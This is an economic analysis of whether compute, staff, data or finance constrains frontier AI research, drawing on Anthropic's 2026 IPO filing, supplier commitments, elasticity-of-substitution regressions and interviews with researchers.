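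Other choices make the ratio too high. The method counts every word equally, although much of the web is advertisements and repeated boilerplate that nobody would pay to recreate. Labs can also generate plain text by machine. At the list price of Anthropic's Sonnet 5, $10 per million output tokens, 1,000 words cost less than two cents, which is less than 1% of the cost of the typist. Such text is a poor substitute for human knowledge that the model lacks, but it would replace much of the filler.

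The comparison also assigns the whole cost of a dataset to one model, although a lab reuses most of its text from one model to the next and other labs train on much of the same text. It also counts only the compute for the final training run, which Denain and Wu found accounts for a minority of spending on research compute. If ten models shared the text and final runs were a fifth of that spending, the ratio for GPT-4 would fall from 300 to 6. Data would still cost more than compute, but how much more depends heavily on guesses like these.

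DeepSeek-V3's ratio is so high largely because DeepSeek trained the model cheaply. A lab that halves its training cost doubles the ratio without using any more text, so a rising ratio is not evidence that text is becoming scarcer.

### Unpaid value and shortage

Kandpal and Raffel argue that, in fairness, labs owe writers far more than they pay. Critics reply that a programmer who learns from a blog post and earns a promotion owes its author nothing. Whichever side is right, the size of the claimed debt does not show how much progress depends on getting more text.

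Whether a shortage of text is holding labs back depends on how much a little more of it would help, not on what all of it would cost to replace. Labs have mostly been able to get more web text when they wanted it. Kandpal and Raffel note that training sets were doubling in size every eight months and still contained only a small fraction of the text on the web. They also cite an experiment in which training on the same data four times lowered a model's quality only slightly.

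Training on text takes compute, even when the text is free. A lab should add text only until the same GPU time would improve the model as much if spent on something else. When chips are scarce, the lab reaches that point sooner and leaves out text it could have had for free, so the shortage of compute limits how much data it uses.

High-quality text is a more likely bottleneck. Recent models train on a growing share of educational writing, which is scarcer than other text, and a lab cannot double the world's stock of good textbooks this year by paying more. Prices don't reflect this shortage because labs get most of these books for the cost of a copy or less. The best evidence of a bottleneck would come from comparing models trained with the same compute but different amounts of this text.

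The law could also create a shortage of text that labs now use without paying. If courts or legislators required labs to obtain consent from every author, the price of text would rise from nearly nothing to whatever authors could negotiate, and many would refuse. A growing number of sites already use a standard file to tell AI companies' crawlers to stay out. There is also no working system for identifying who wrote most web pages, so a lab willing to pay might not know whom to pay. It could then have spare chips and plenty of cash but still be unable to get the text it wanted.

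## How the labs divide their spending

A lab's accounts show how much its managers were willing to spend on each of chips, staff and data. Few labs publish them. The most detailed are in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public. Its accounts covered the period to the end of June. Amendments added unaudited third-quarter results on 2 November and updated the contract totals on 10 November.

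### Anthropic's costs by period

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that Anthropic's operating loss was $2.1 billion in the first half of 2025 and $693 million in the first half of 2026. Adding revenue of $1.16 billion and $16.29 billion gives total operating costs of about $3.3 billion and $16.98 billion, respectively.

| Billions of dollars | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
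|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure, all uses | 2.33 | 8.95 |
| – serving paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| – free access to Claude, at most | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| – training, research and internal use, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 |
| Sales, marketing and partner fees | 0.12 | 3.1 |
| Share-based pay | 0.29 | 2.2 |
| Total operating costs | 3.3 | 16.98 |
| Compute as a share of the total | 71% | 53% |

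The compute rows come from Tom's Hardware, which estimated the split between free access and research. The sales row comes from sales and marketing's share of revenue, which was 10% in the first period and 19% in the second. Tom's Hardware reports a 16-fold rise in sales and marketing spending, but these shares imply a rise of about 27-fold. The difference is under $0.1 billion in 2025 and barely affects what follows.

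The rows overlap, so they don't add up to the total. Anthropic appears to record the compute for free access under sales and marketing, and share-based pay covers staff in every department. The remaining $2.7 billion to $3.4 billion of costs for the first half of 2026 includes salaries, offices, lawyers and purchased data. Excluding sales staff's salaries, employees therefore accounted for between 13% and 33% of total costs, and compute accounted for more than that on any reading of the figures.

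### Why a falling share need not mean plentiful compute

Compute's share of Anthropic's spending fell by 18 percentage points in a year, even though the company nearly quadrupled its compute spending. Its other costs together grew faster, about eightfold, from roughly $1 billion to $8 billion. Sales costs and share-based pay account for about two-thirds of that increase.

Neither item has much to do with how scarce chips were. The cloud companies that resell Claude keep a cut that grows with sales and does not fund research. Share-based pay rises with the company's valuation, and accounting rules determine when it is recorded. If Anthropic had already recorded the $2.9 billion of restricted stock units that it would have owed on a June listing, compute's share would have been 45% instead of 53%, with no change in chips or staff.

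The cost-share rule from the first section applies to inputs that a lab combines to produce research, so the totals should exclude the costs of serving and selling. Anthropic's remaining costs were about $2.2 billion in the first half of 2025 and $11.5 billion in the first half of 2026. Research compute was at least 55% of the first figure and 52% of the second. Excluding share-based pay as well raises compute's share to 64% in both periods. The exact match is partly luck, because these figures still include administration and legal costs, and some of the excluded share-based pay went to sales staff. But there is no sign in them that compute became a much smaller part of research.

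The prices in the accounts are also old. Because capacity is bought 12 to 18 months ahead, the chips Anthropic used in early 2026 were ordered between mid-2024 and mid-2025, when its quarterly revenue was still under $1 billion. Anthropic records the expense only when a supplier makes the capacity available, so chips it wants but can't get add nothing to its recorded spending. Chips it gets under old contracts cost much less than they would on the open market.

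In late 2026, short-term B300s rented for 43% more than reserved ones. If Anthropic's research compute were worth that much more than the company paid for it, compute would make up roughly 60% of research-side costs in the first half of 2026, eight points above the recorded share. The true premium in that period may have been smaller, since rents rose during the year.

| Period | Compute, billions of dollars | Operating costs, billions of dollars | Compute's share |
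|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 2.33 | 3.3 | 71% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 2.05 | 4.5 | 46% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 3.40 | 6.40 | 53% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 5.55 | 10.58 | 52% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 9.86 | 17.52 | 56% |

The 2025 figures in this table follow from growth rates reported by Financial Express and CNN Chile. Compute's share fell unevenly, dropping to 46% within one quarter of the 71% reading. In the third quarter of 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit. If it recorded the whole sum in that quarter, compute was about 69% of its costs excluding the settlement, close to the first-half figure. The settlement alone could therefore have lowered compute's share by more than 20 points.

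Anthropic's adjusted results remove some of these distortions by leaving out share-based pay and some other items. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* puts the adjusted operating margin at 19% in the second quarter of 2026 and 15% in the third. Those margins imply adjusted costs of $9.4 billion and $14.4 billion, with compute's share rising from 59% to 68%.

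Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter. At a 43% premium, about $1.5 billion of that was extra cost for the same chips. Without the premium, compute's share would have been about 65%, so the premium explains three to four points of the nine-point rise. The rest came from buying more compute. A lab that increases its compute purchases faster than its other spending while prices rise probably can't easily do without the chips. This is the best evidence of scarcity in the cost shares, though it covers only one quarter.

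Anthropic's compute share will soon be harder to interpret because the company is changing how it obtains chips. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, it is starting to buy chips from suppliers such as Broadcom and install them in rented data centres, according to Hindustan Times. A company spreads the price of a chip it owns over several years, and it records interest on loans and some leases outside operating costs. Compute's share of operating costs could therefore fall even if Anthropic pays just as much for each hour of use.

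### Cash and commitments

Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026, thezvi reports. It had raised $141.1 billion since its founding, so it had spent a net total of less than $10 billion of investors' money. Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* reports that interest on the cash alone brought in more than $1 billion in the first half of the year.

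Anthropic's commitments to suppliers are far larger. The 2 November amendment listed $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Eight days later the total was $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). About half of the total is due before the end of 2030, and much of the rest runs to 2045.

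| Supplier | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion in rent for Google-designed chips | Five-year leases | Only if Broadcom defaults |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | To 2033 | Only for an uncorrected serious breach |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, from early 2027 on 90 days' notice |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | To 2036 | Only for an uncorrected serious breach |
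| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | To 2033 | Only for a breach or undelivered capacity |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | Only for late or poor delivery, or a breach |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | $34.9 billion lapses if Lambda cannot lease the site in time |

The terms come from Tom's Hardware, except for the Google total, which Rijo takes from the amendment. The seven contracts add up to about $644 billion, leaving roughly $250 billion for others, probably including long leases on data centres. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* notes that the headline total omits another $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments under agreements with no fixed dollar amount. These agreements probably include a supply deal with AMD and one for more Google chips, to be delivered from 2028.

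About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is conditional or can be terminated, according to *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026), a note by the investment firm AdValorem. The SpaceXAI contract and the conditional part of the Lambda contract would account for about $155 billion of that. The remaining commitments are firm and total more than five times Anthropic's cash in June.

### Whether money or delivery is the limit

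Commitments that large don't necessarily mean a company is short of money, because the bills are spread over two decades. Comparing them with the money available over the same years is a better test than comparing them with today's cash.

Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that its share listing on 19 November raised $81.3 billion, of which about $79.4 billion goes to the company and the rest to existing shareholders. A private sale of shares to business partners adds $26 billion. Together, the company's existing cash and investments and its proceeds from the two sales come to about $237 billion before fees.

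In the third quarter, Anthropic had about $11.3 billion of revenue left after paying for everything except compute, ignoring a $2.0 billion non-cash donation charge. At that pace, it would collect about $192 billion more by the end of 2030. Together with its cash, that makes $429 billion, compared with $447.5 billion of commitments over the same period.

So Anthropic could pay for nearly all of that compute even if its revenue never grew again. Revenue would probably not stay flat with so many more chips, and modest growth would cover the rest. But if revenue fell by a quarter and other costs stayed the same, Anthropic would be about $90 billion short. It could recover most of that by ending the SpaceXAI contract in 2027, but it would then have fewer chips.

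Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, stresses that the company owes fixed sums while its customers are free to leave. Five customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If two of them moved to a rival, money might soon become the scarce input. Signs of this would include cancelled contracts and lower short-term compute prices for other buyers.

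In 2026, however, delivery of capacity looks like a tighter limit than money. Another $10 billion would have done little for a company that already had $132 billion, because it could not have bought more long-term capacity for immediate use. It could only have rented more hours on the expensive short-term market or signed contracts for later years, both of which Anthropic did.

The payment schedule is also consistent with a limit on how much compute suppliers can deliver. Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter was almost five times its level a year earlier, and reached an annual rate of $39 billion. The $70.7 billion due over the next 12 months is only 1.8 times that rate. With this much cash and a stated shortage of chips, Anthropic would presumably have signed for faster growth if suppliers had offered it at an acceptable price. However, caution about demand could also explain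 the slower growth, and Anthropic may not pay for chips in the same year it uses them.

The Financial Times reported in November that Anthropic had also agreed to spend $3.4 billion on gas-fired generators, though Reuters could not independently verify the report. A lab short only of money would have no reason to spend it on generators.

Investors' behaviour supports the same conclusion. By the first section's test, a lab short of money would have to accept costly terms to raise it. Anthropic sold roughly a tenth of its shares for $105 billion. It priced them at $83, above the $70 to $78 range set eight days earlier, and sold 980 million shares instead of the planned 825 million. The stock opened at $111.50, so buyers wanted more shares than the company offered.

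The listing is weaker evidence of plentiful finance than it looks, because some of the shareholders are also suppliers. The investors in the private sale were AMD, Broadcom, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, all of which sell chips or computing capacity. Amazon and Google also held stakes worth over $100 billion each at the listing price. A supplier that owns part of its customer may accept a lower return on the shares because it expects to earn the money back on chips. It may also charge that customer a different price for compute than it would charge an unrelated one. Some of the finance may therefore be part of the price of compute.

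Anthropic may be unusual. A lab without its revenue or investors could be short of money even when the same chips were available, and a neocloud that lost its lenders would be short of money too. But for the buyer with the best accounts, more cash in 2026 would have brought forward very little research.

### How much research compute goes to final training runs

Anthropic's filing puts training, experiments and internal use in one category. Denain and Wu tried to separate the compute labs use for the final training runs of released models from the compute they use for other research. That research includes small tests of new ideas, experiments that check whether an idea still works in larger models, generating synthetic data, and training models that are never released.

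| Developer | Period of spending | Research compute | Share to final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | About $480 million |
| MiniMax | Fourth quarter of 2024 to third quarter of 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | About $32 million |
| Z.ai | Second half of 2024 to first half of 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | About $27 million |

The OpenAI figures come from an earlier estimate by Epoch AI. The total spending figures for the two Chinese developers come from documents they published before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026. Z.ai appears as Zhipu AI in another Epoch AI article.

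The study calculates the cost of final runs from the bottom up. For each model released by the two Chinese companies, it takes the number of arithmetic operations in training from Epoch AI's database, or estimates a range where the developer published too little. It then converts operations into dollars with the formula in the section on utilization. Because companies spend on a model before they release it, the study matches each spending period to the models released one quarter later.

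Each conversion has a wide margin of error. With a rental price between $1.50 and $3.00 per GPU-hour and the paper's 15% to 35% range for pre-training utilization, the same run costs 4.7 times as much at the highest price and lowest utilization as at the lowest price and highest utilization. The analysis used 50,000 random combinations from these ranges and recalculated the share for each. Every combination applied one price and one utilization rate to all of a company's models, so an error in either shifts the whole estimate instead of averaging out across models.

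MiniMax's share is the least certain of the three because the company had not published enough about its video model, Hailuo 02. Estimates of the model's training cost range from $5 million to $51 million, with a median of $18 million. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share from 22.6% to about 12%, with a range of 6.4% to 23.5%. This figure is too low, because the research spending in the denominator still includes work on Hailuo. Z.ai's true share is probably below the estimated 12.3%, because its documents cover computing services that it bought from others but leave out research on its own machines.

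These figures are shares of spending. Final runs account for a larger share of useful operations, because experiments waste more chip time. If final runs made up 10% of spending and reached 30% utilization while everything else reached 15%, they would account for 18% of useful operations.

Despite the wide ranges, there is good evidence that these labs spent most of their research compute on work other than final training runs. Final runs would have had to cost five times what Epoch AI estimated to make up half of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Two much smaller companies in another country, with different products, also spent most of their research compute on other work.

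The differences between the companies are less informative. A company behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, because it can copy what works, learn from rumours and publications, or train on the output of better models. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. MiniMax's higher share fits this theory, but Z.ai is also behind the frontier and its share is similar to OpenAI's. The paper calls the evidence inconclusive.

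### What heavy spending on experiments says about ideas and scale

A lab can use a GPU-hour to test an idea or to make its next model bigger. If it spends nine times as much on experiments and other research as on final training runs, that does not necessarily mean ideas matter nine times as much as scale.

A simple calculation shows why that goes too far. Suppose a model's capability depends on its final training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and that 1% more compute for experiments raises efficiency by a%. The lab gets the best model when final runs receive 1 / (1 + a) of its research compute. At a = 1, the split is even. For final runs to get only a tenth, a would have to be 9, which is implausible because doubling experiment compute would then make training about 500 times as efficient.

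So something else must be lowering the share of spending that goes to final runs. Part of the reason is that an improvement discovered this year also makes next year's models cheaper to train, but the simple calculation counts the benefit for only one model. If each discovery served five generations of models, a lab could justify spending much more on experiments than it could for a single release.

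Final runs also face constraints that would limit their size without making scale less useful for capability. The largest runs need many thousands of fast-linked chips in one place, while experiments can use smaller clusters. A run that lasts six months delays the product by six months. A bigger model also costs more to serve to every customer, so a lab short of serving capacity may prefer a smaller one even if it could afford to train a larger one.

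Labs' spending on experiments shows that most of what they pay for progress goes to finding out what works, but it doesn't show that researchers are scarcer than chips. Experiments consist largely of compute, and a lab that devotes 90% of its research chips to them is using chips to choose between ideas. If good ideas were the scarce input, the lab would run out of experiments worth running and put the spare chips into a larger final training run. Labs that keep the final run small therefore seem to have plenty of ideas left to test.

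The ratio also makes a leading lab's knowledge valuable. A competitor that learned the results of OpenAI's exploration could in principle train similar models for about $500 million instead of $5 billion. This is consistent with the high pay of people who know which experiments failed.

### GPT-5's smaller training run

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is the clearest case of a lab choosing to scale down. Epoch AI estimated that year that OpenAI had used less compute to train it than to train GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier. OpenAI has published neither figure, so Epoch inferred this from the models' apparent size, speed and price. Until then, each of OpenAI's main generations had used far more training compute than the one before.

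Epoch AI's explanation was that reinforcement learning had become a cheaper way to improve models than a larger pre-training run. Labs had spent little on reinforcement learning before 2024, so they could increase that spending many times over at modest total cost. Reinforcement learning was also faster with a smaller model, because each attempt at a task took less computing, and OpenAI was under pressure to release quickly.

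In terms of the calculation above, a new method temporarily raised the return on experiments, so it made sense to give final runs a smaller share. A shortage of chips would strengthen the case for doing so. A smaller GPT-5 left more chips for other research and cost less to serve to hundreds of millions of users.

OpenAI's flagship model got smaller in 2025, even though cloud companies sold out of GPUs that year, so the size of final training runs is a poor signal of whether compute is scarce. Epoch AI also expected the saving from training a smaller model to be temporary. Once reinforcement learning uses about as much compute as pre-training, a lab can no longer multiply it for little extra compute, and larger models become worth training again.

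### Staff and hardware in older estimates

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, by Cottier and colleagues (2024), was the best-known breakdown of model development costs before any frontier lab had published its accounts. It covered four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Computing hardware made up 47% to 67% of the total, research staff (including their equity) 29% to 49%, and energy 2% to 6%.

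For hardware, the estimate spread the purchase price of chips, servers and network equipment over their useful lives and assigned each model a share of that cost based on how long it used them. For staff, it multiplied the number of people credited on a model by an assumed level of pay and by the share of their time they probably spent on it. The staff figure therefore depends on guesses about pay, which the labs did not disclose.

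The 2024 estimate assumed that developing a model took between about 1.2 and 4 times the compute of its final run. Later figures for OpenAI and Z.ai imply a multiple of 8 to 10. If staff were 40% of total spending at a multiple of 2, the same staff would be about 14% at a multiple of 8. This calculation overstates the drop, because the additional experiments would have needed more staff too, but it suggests that the estimate gave staff too large a share.

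Compute was at least 52% to 55% of Anthropic's research-side costs in the two half-years above, near the bottom of the 51% to 71% that hardware and energy together took in the 2024 estimate. The comparison is loose because the estimate covers single models, while Anthropic's accounts cover the whole company over six months. The remaining costs, at most 45% to 48%, also include administration, lawyers, offices and data, so staff alone must have taken less than that.

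The rough agreement is still surprising, because Anthropic's research compute grew fivefold between the two half-years and is far above what any lab spent when GPT-4 was trained. If labs could swap compute and staff very easily, or only with great difficulty, a large change in their relative price should have moved the shares. But Anthropic was paying for most of its compute under old contracts, so the price it faced may have changed little. In that case, stable shares would be consistent with any elasticity of substitution.

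OpenAI's accounts for 2025 point to a similar division. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, the writer Ed Zitron made the accounts public and the Financial Times verified them. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, and close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier. These payments are an imperfect measure of compute spending. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue would make the figure too high, and OpenAI's chip rentals from other companies would make it too low. Compute was about 57% of Anthropic's costs in the first nine months of 2025.

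## Estimates and surveys of what more compute or more staff would add

Compute made up roughly the same share of Anthropic's research spending in early 2025 and early 2026. That could happen whether a lab can easily substitute between chips and people or barely can. Telling which is true would take either a longer record in which the price of compute changed a lot relative to pay, or answers from researchers who work with both compute and staff.

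### From wages and rents to an elasticity

In logarithms, the first section's spending rule becomes a straight line that links quantities to prices, where s is again the elasticity of substitution:

ln(K / L) = s × ln(w / r) + constant

K is research compute, L is staff, w is the wage and r is the price of a unit of compute. If the wage doubles relative to the price of compute, s is 2 if the lab then uses four times as much compute per employee, and 0.5 if it uses only 41% more. One can estimate s by regression, which means fitting a line through figures from several labs over several years and taking its slope.

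### Whitfill and Wu's two answers

Whitfill and Wu fitted this line to DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. Those years give 25 observations, although they report 27 for the regressions. Each lab gets its own constant, so lasting differences between labs in compute per person do not affect the slope. They also assume that AI systems did none of the research work before 2025.

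Most of the inputs are themselves estimates.

| Quantity | Where it comes from | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | PitchBook headcounts | Includes operations and product staff |
| Wage | DeepMind's accounts for 2014–2023 and OpenAI's for 2016–2018; job advertisements, salary websites and news reports for the rest | Assumes that salary is always 40% of total pay |
| Price of compute | Epoch AI's rental rates, converted to dollars per unit of arithmetic | Guesses which chips each lab used in each year |
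| Training compute | Epoch AI's database, summed over a lab's models in each year | Repeats the previous year's figure when a lab released no major model |
| Research compute | One third of training compute | Uses the same third for every lab and year |

The one third comes from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

In the simpler version of the regression, s is 2.58. A 1% rise in the wage relative to the price of compute goes with about 2.6% more compute per employee, so labs seem to replace staff with compute easily. The other version counts experiments instead of raw compute, assuming that research needs experiments close in size to the newest model, and its estimate of s is −0.10. In theory s cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If s is zero, extra staff add nothing unless the lab can also run more experiments.

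If AI systems learn to do researchers' work, a lab with a fixed stock of chips could keep raising its research effort by running more AI researchers, provided the result of 2.58 is right. If the result of zero is right, the lab's chips would limit that effort.

### What counts as an experiment

The same facts can produce both answers. Suppose that over three years a lab's training compute grows 64-fold and its staff eightfold, roughly the growth rates other researchers have estimated for frontier labs. Research compute also grows 64-fold, because the study fixes it at a third of training compute. Compute becomes half as expensive relative to staff.

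Compute per employee has then risen eightfold while the wage has doubled relative to the price of compute, and since 2³ = 8, s is 3. Now suppose that each experiment needs 64 times as much compute as before. Compute is half as expensive relative to the wage, so an experiment costs 32 times as much relative to the wage. The lab runs as many experiments as before with eight times the staff, so experiments per employee have fallen to an eighth. Since 32^0.6 = 8, s is 0.6.

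The method breaks down between these two cases. If experiments had to grow only fourfold, each would cost twice as much relative to the wage, yet the lab would be running twice as many per employee. The estimate of s would then be −1, so something other than prices must have driven the purchases, perhaps new methods that needed more computation or investors willing to pay for scale.

The fixed one third also makes the number of frontier-sized experiments constant by assumption, and Whitfill and Wu concede in a footnote that this version "could be badly wrong" if the ratio really changed. Training compute then appears on both sides of the equation. Subtracting it from both sides leaves a regression of headcount on the wage, the price of compute and the size of training runs, so no information about experiments enters the estimate. This version explains 98% of the variation in compute per employee,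 but that figure means little because training compute is on both sides.

Their argument against the simpler version has the same flaw. They reason that if raw compute were the right measure, adding training compute to the regression should not change the slope. But training compute here is just three times research compute, so it reflects everything else that affected how much compute a lab used that year, and adding it could change the slope even if the simpler version were correct.

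An error in the ratio distorts the estimate of s only if the error changes over time, because an error by the same factor throughout changes only the constant. Epoch AI put final training runs at about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, so compute for experiments may have grown much faster than compute for training runs. If it grew eight times as fast over the three years of the example, s would be 6 by the first calculation and 0 by the second.

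*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Barnett, who traced how much compute researchers had used to develop the techniques in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3. About half the techniques needed less than the equivalent of eight H100s, or around 10^21 operations. That many operations would cost about $2,600 if the chips ran at 30% of their theoretical maximum and each cost $2.74 an hour. If such experiments are typical, the raw-compute version of the regression is closer to the truth.

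The other half may matter more, though. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports research suggesting that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. Gundlach and co-workers, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, estimate that pre-training algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Barnett's count also leaves out techniques that failed and the large runs labs use to check that a discovery made with little compute still holds.

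### Few labs, moving prices and rationed chips

Whitfill and Wu reran both versions with different samples and data. Standard errors are in brackets and, in every row but the last, account for guesswork in the data.

| Check | Raw compute | Frontier-sized experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
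| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |
| Local wages in place of labs' own | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The paper describes its results as qualitatively similar throughout, which is too generous for raw compute. Changing how compute prices are calculated lowers s from 2.58 to 0.89, from above 1 to below it, and from 2020 onwards the estimate is too imprecise to rule out 1. The experiments version is steadier, as expected, because prices contribute so little to it.

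The sample also covers only four labs. DeepMind supplies 11 of the observations, and Anthropic and DeepSeek together supply only a handful. The regressions include a constant for each lab but none for each year, so the slope comes mostly from trends the labs shared over the decade, when compute got cheaper, pay rose and labs grew much larger. Anything else that pushed labs towards more compute in those years, such as the discovery that larger models reliably perform better, counts as a response to prices.

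Prices also respond to what the labs do. When all of them want more chips, chip rents rise, so the wage falls relative to the price of compute while compute per employee goes up. This pushes the estimated slope below the true one. A change that makes researchers better at using compute has the opposite effect, because it raises both their pay and the compute they use. The last row of the table is an attempted correction. It uses only the part of the ratio of wages to compute prices that local pay for skilled workers predicts, since one lab's hiring should hardly affect local pay. The estimates barely change, but local pay also follows a trend over the decade, and in the experiments version it predicts the ratio only weakly.

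Rationing distorts the estimates more than any of these problems, because the method assumes that labs could buy as much as they wanted at the price in the data. The lab in the first section had $100 million, an s of 1 and a supplier who would sell it only half the GPU-hours it wanted, so it moved the unspent $25 million to staff. If other labs did the same and wages rose by half, its $75 million for staff would buy only as many people as $50 million did before. Compute per employee would halve, while the wage would rise by half relative to the list price of $2. A line through the points before and after these changes has a slope of −1.7, although the true s is 1. Using the shadow price of $6 instead of the list price gives a slope of exactly 1.

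Nobody publishes shadow prices, and the sample includes 2023, when customers without a contract paid more than twice the one-year contract rate for an H100. Negative slopes like those in the table could therefore be caused by the shortage as easily as by the nature of research, and 27 observations are too few to tell which.

### What researchers say when asked

In March 2024 the research organisation Forethought interviewed five current or former employees of leading AI companies, and it published their answers in *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). The interviewers asked each to imagine that their company had 30 AI copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which would increase labour 900-fold. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate, and the copies would run on additional compute. The interviewers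 then asked how long a past project would have taken under these conditions, and how quickly the company would make the progress otherwise expected over 3, 10 and 30 years.

| Researcher | A past project | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% faster | 3 years' worth in 2; 10 in 4 or 5; 30 in 10 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times faster | 5 years' worth in 18 months |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times faster, possibly much more | 60 years' worth in 3 |
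| 4 | 10 times faster | 3 years' worth in about 4 months; 10 in 3 or 4 years |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 years' worth in 1; 10 in 1 or 2 |

Forethought summarises this as progress 2 to 20 times faster, though Researcher 1's three-year answer is only 1.5 times. Most of the five researchers said the main limit was how long experiments take to run. They disagreed widely about how much more research the same chips could support if the work were done better. One said eliminating bugs would speed up experiments by 5%, while two others said it would speed them up two to five times. One said allocating chips and people better would speed up a project by 10 to 100 times, while another said it "doesn't matter very much".

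The formula behind Whitfill and Wu's estimates turns these answers into rough values of s. With 900 times the labour, the same compute and equal weights, research effort doubles at s = 0.5, rises about eightfold at 0.8 and thirtyfold at 1. The five interviewees' speed-ups of 1.5 to 20 times would put s between about 0.4 and 0.9, which would make the inputs hard to swap, though far easier than the estimate near zero suggests. But part of ordinary progress comes from larger training runs, which the scenario leaves unchanged. If that part is half, research has to go 39 times faster for overall progress to go 20 times faster, and the top of the range moves just above 1. Low answers may also have little to do with compute. One interviewee pointed out that adding engineers can slow a project down because they make work for one another.

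The interviews are weaker evidence about what labs lack today than they seem. If any one input grew 900-fold, something else would hold research back, and the script had no matching question about 900 times the compute. Some answers did describe the present, but they differed. One researcher said that compute already limited experiments because jobs were backlogged, though a backlog is weak evidence where teams don't pay for their chips. Interviewees also said that coding time usually limits small experiments, and one thought that fine-tuning was limited more by talent than by compute. One-year H100 rents were falling that spring, so the wider market was loosening during the interviews. The five interviewees came from the interviewers' professional networks, and Forethought thinks they represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress.

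In a larger survey, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, asked AI researchers in universities and companies what they would do with more money, a question that comes closer to identifying the binding input. Most would put extra funding into talent first, according to two of the people who ran the survey, interviewed in AIhub's *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024). Researchers who had to change their plans blamed a lack of talent or data more often than a lack of compute.

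Most respondents to the CSET survey do not work at frontier labs, and its results suggest that frontier researchers would answer differently. The heaviest users of compute worried more about running short of it and more often made it their top budget priority. Researchers who have never had a large cluster also tend to choose projects that don't need one, and may then honestly report that compute has not held them back.

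Lab researchers' other opinions are hard to reconcile with a hard compute limit. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from labs and universities in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical than the lab researchers that automated research would lead to explosive growth. If working at a lab taught people that chips cap progress however much labour there is, we would expect the lab researchers to be more sceptical. They may expect automated researchers to need far fewer experiments, or have other reasons for optimism, including an interest in their employers' success.

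Both the interviews and the prices of 2026 suggest that compute is the scarcest input at the frontier, but they concern different margins. Anthropic kept chips in research when they could have served paying customers, which shows how much its managers valued one more chip-hour. The interviewees were guessing about a world with hundreds of times more labour. A lab could be short of chips now and still gain a great deal from more good researchers, as the extreme pay of a few people also suggests.

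### Cunningham and colleagues' model and its missing data

Cunningham and colleagues consider Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive and build a model that does not require a value for s. They combine staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers into one quantity, research effort, whose growth is the average of the inputs' growth weighted by their shares of spending. They put growth in staff and in experiment compute at about threefold a year each. Compute for running AI researchers has lately grown much faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. They still estimate threefold growth for research effort as a whole, because they assume that this third input takes only a small share of spending. That assumption may not hold for long. If compute for AI researchers kept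 growing faster than the other inputs, the spending shares would shift in a way that depends on s.

The paper's main calculation tests whether AI's own contribution to research could keep AI progress accelerating with no growth in other inputs. It measures capability with an Epoch AI index on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7. For progress to keep accelerating, each extra point would have to raise research effort by about 15%. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and the leading models had gained 16 points since Anthropic launched Claude Code, which works out to 9% a point. Reaching 15% a point over those 16 points would have taken a more than ninefold gain, and the paper considers even the fourfold figure very likely too high.

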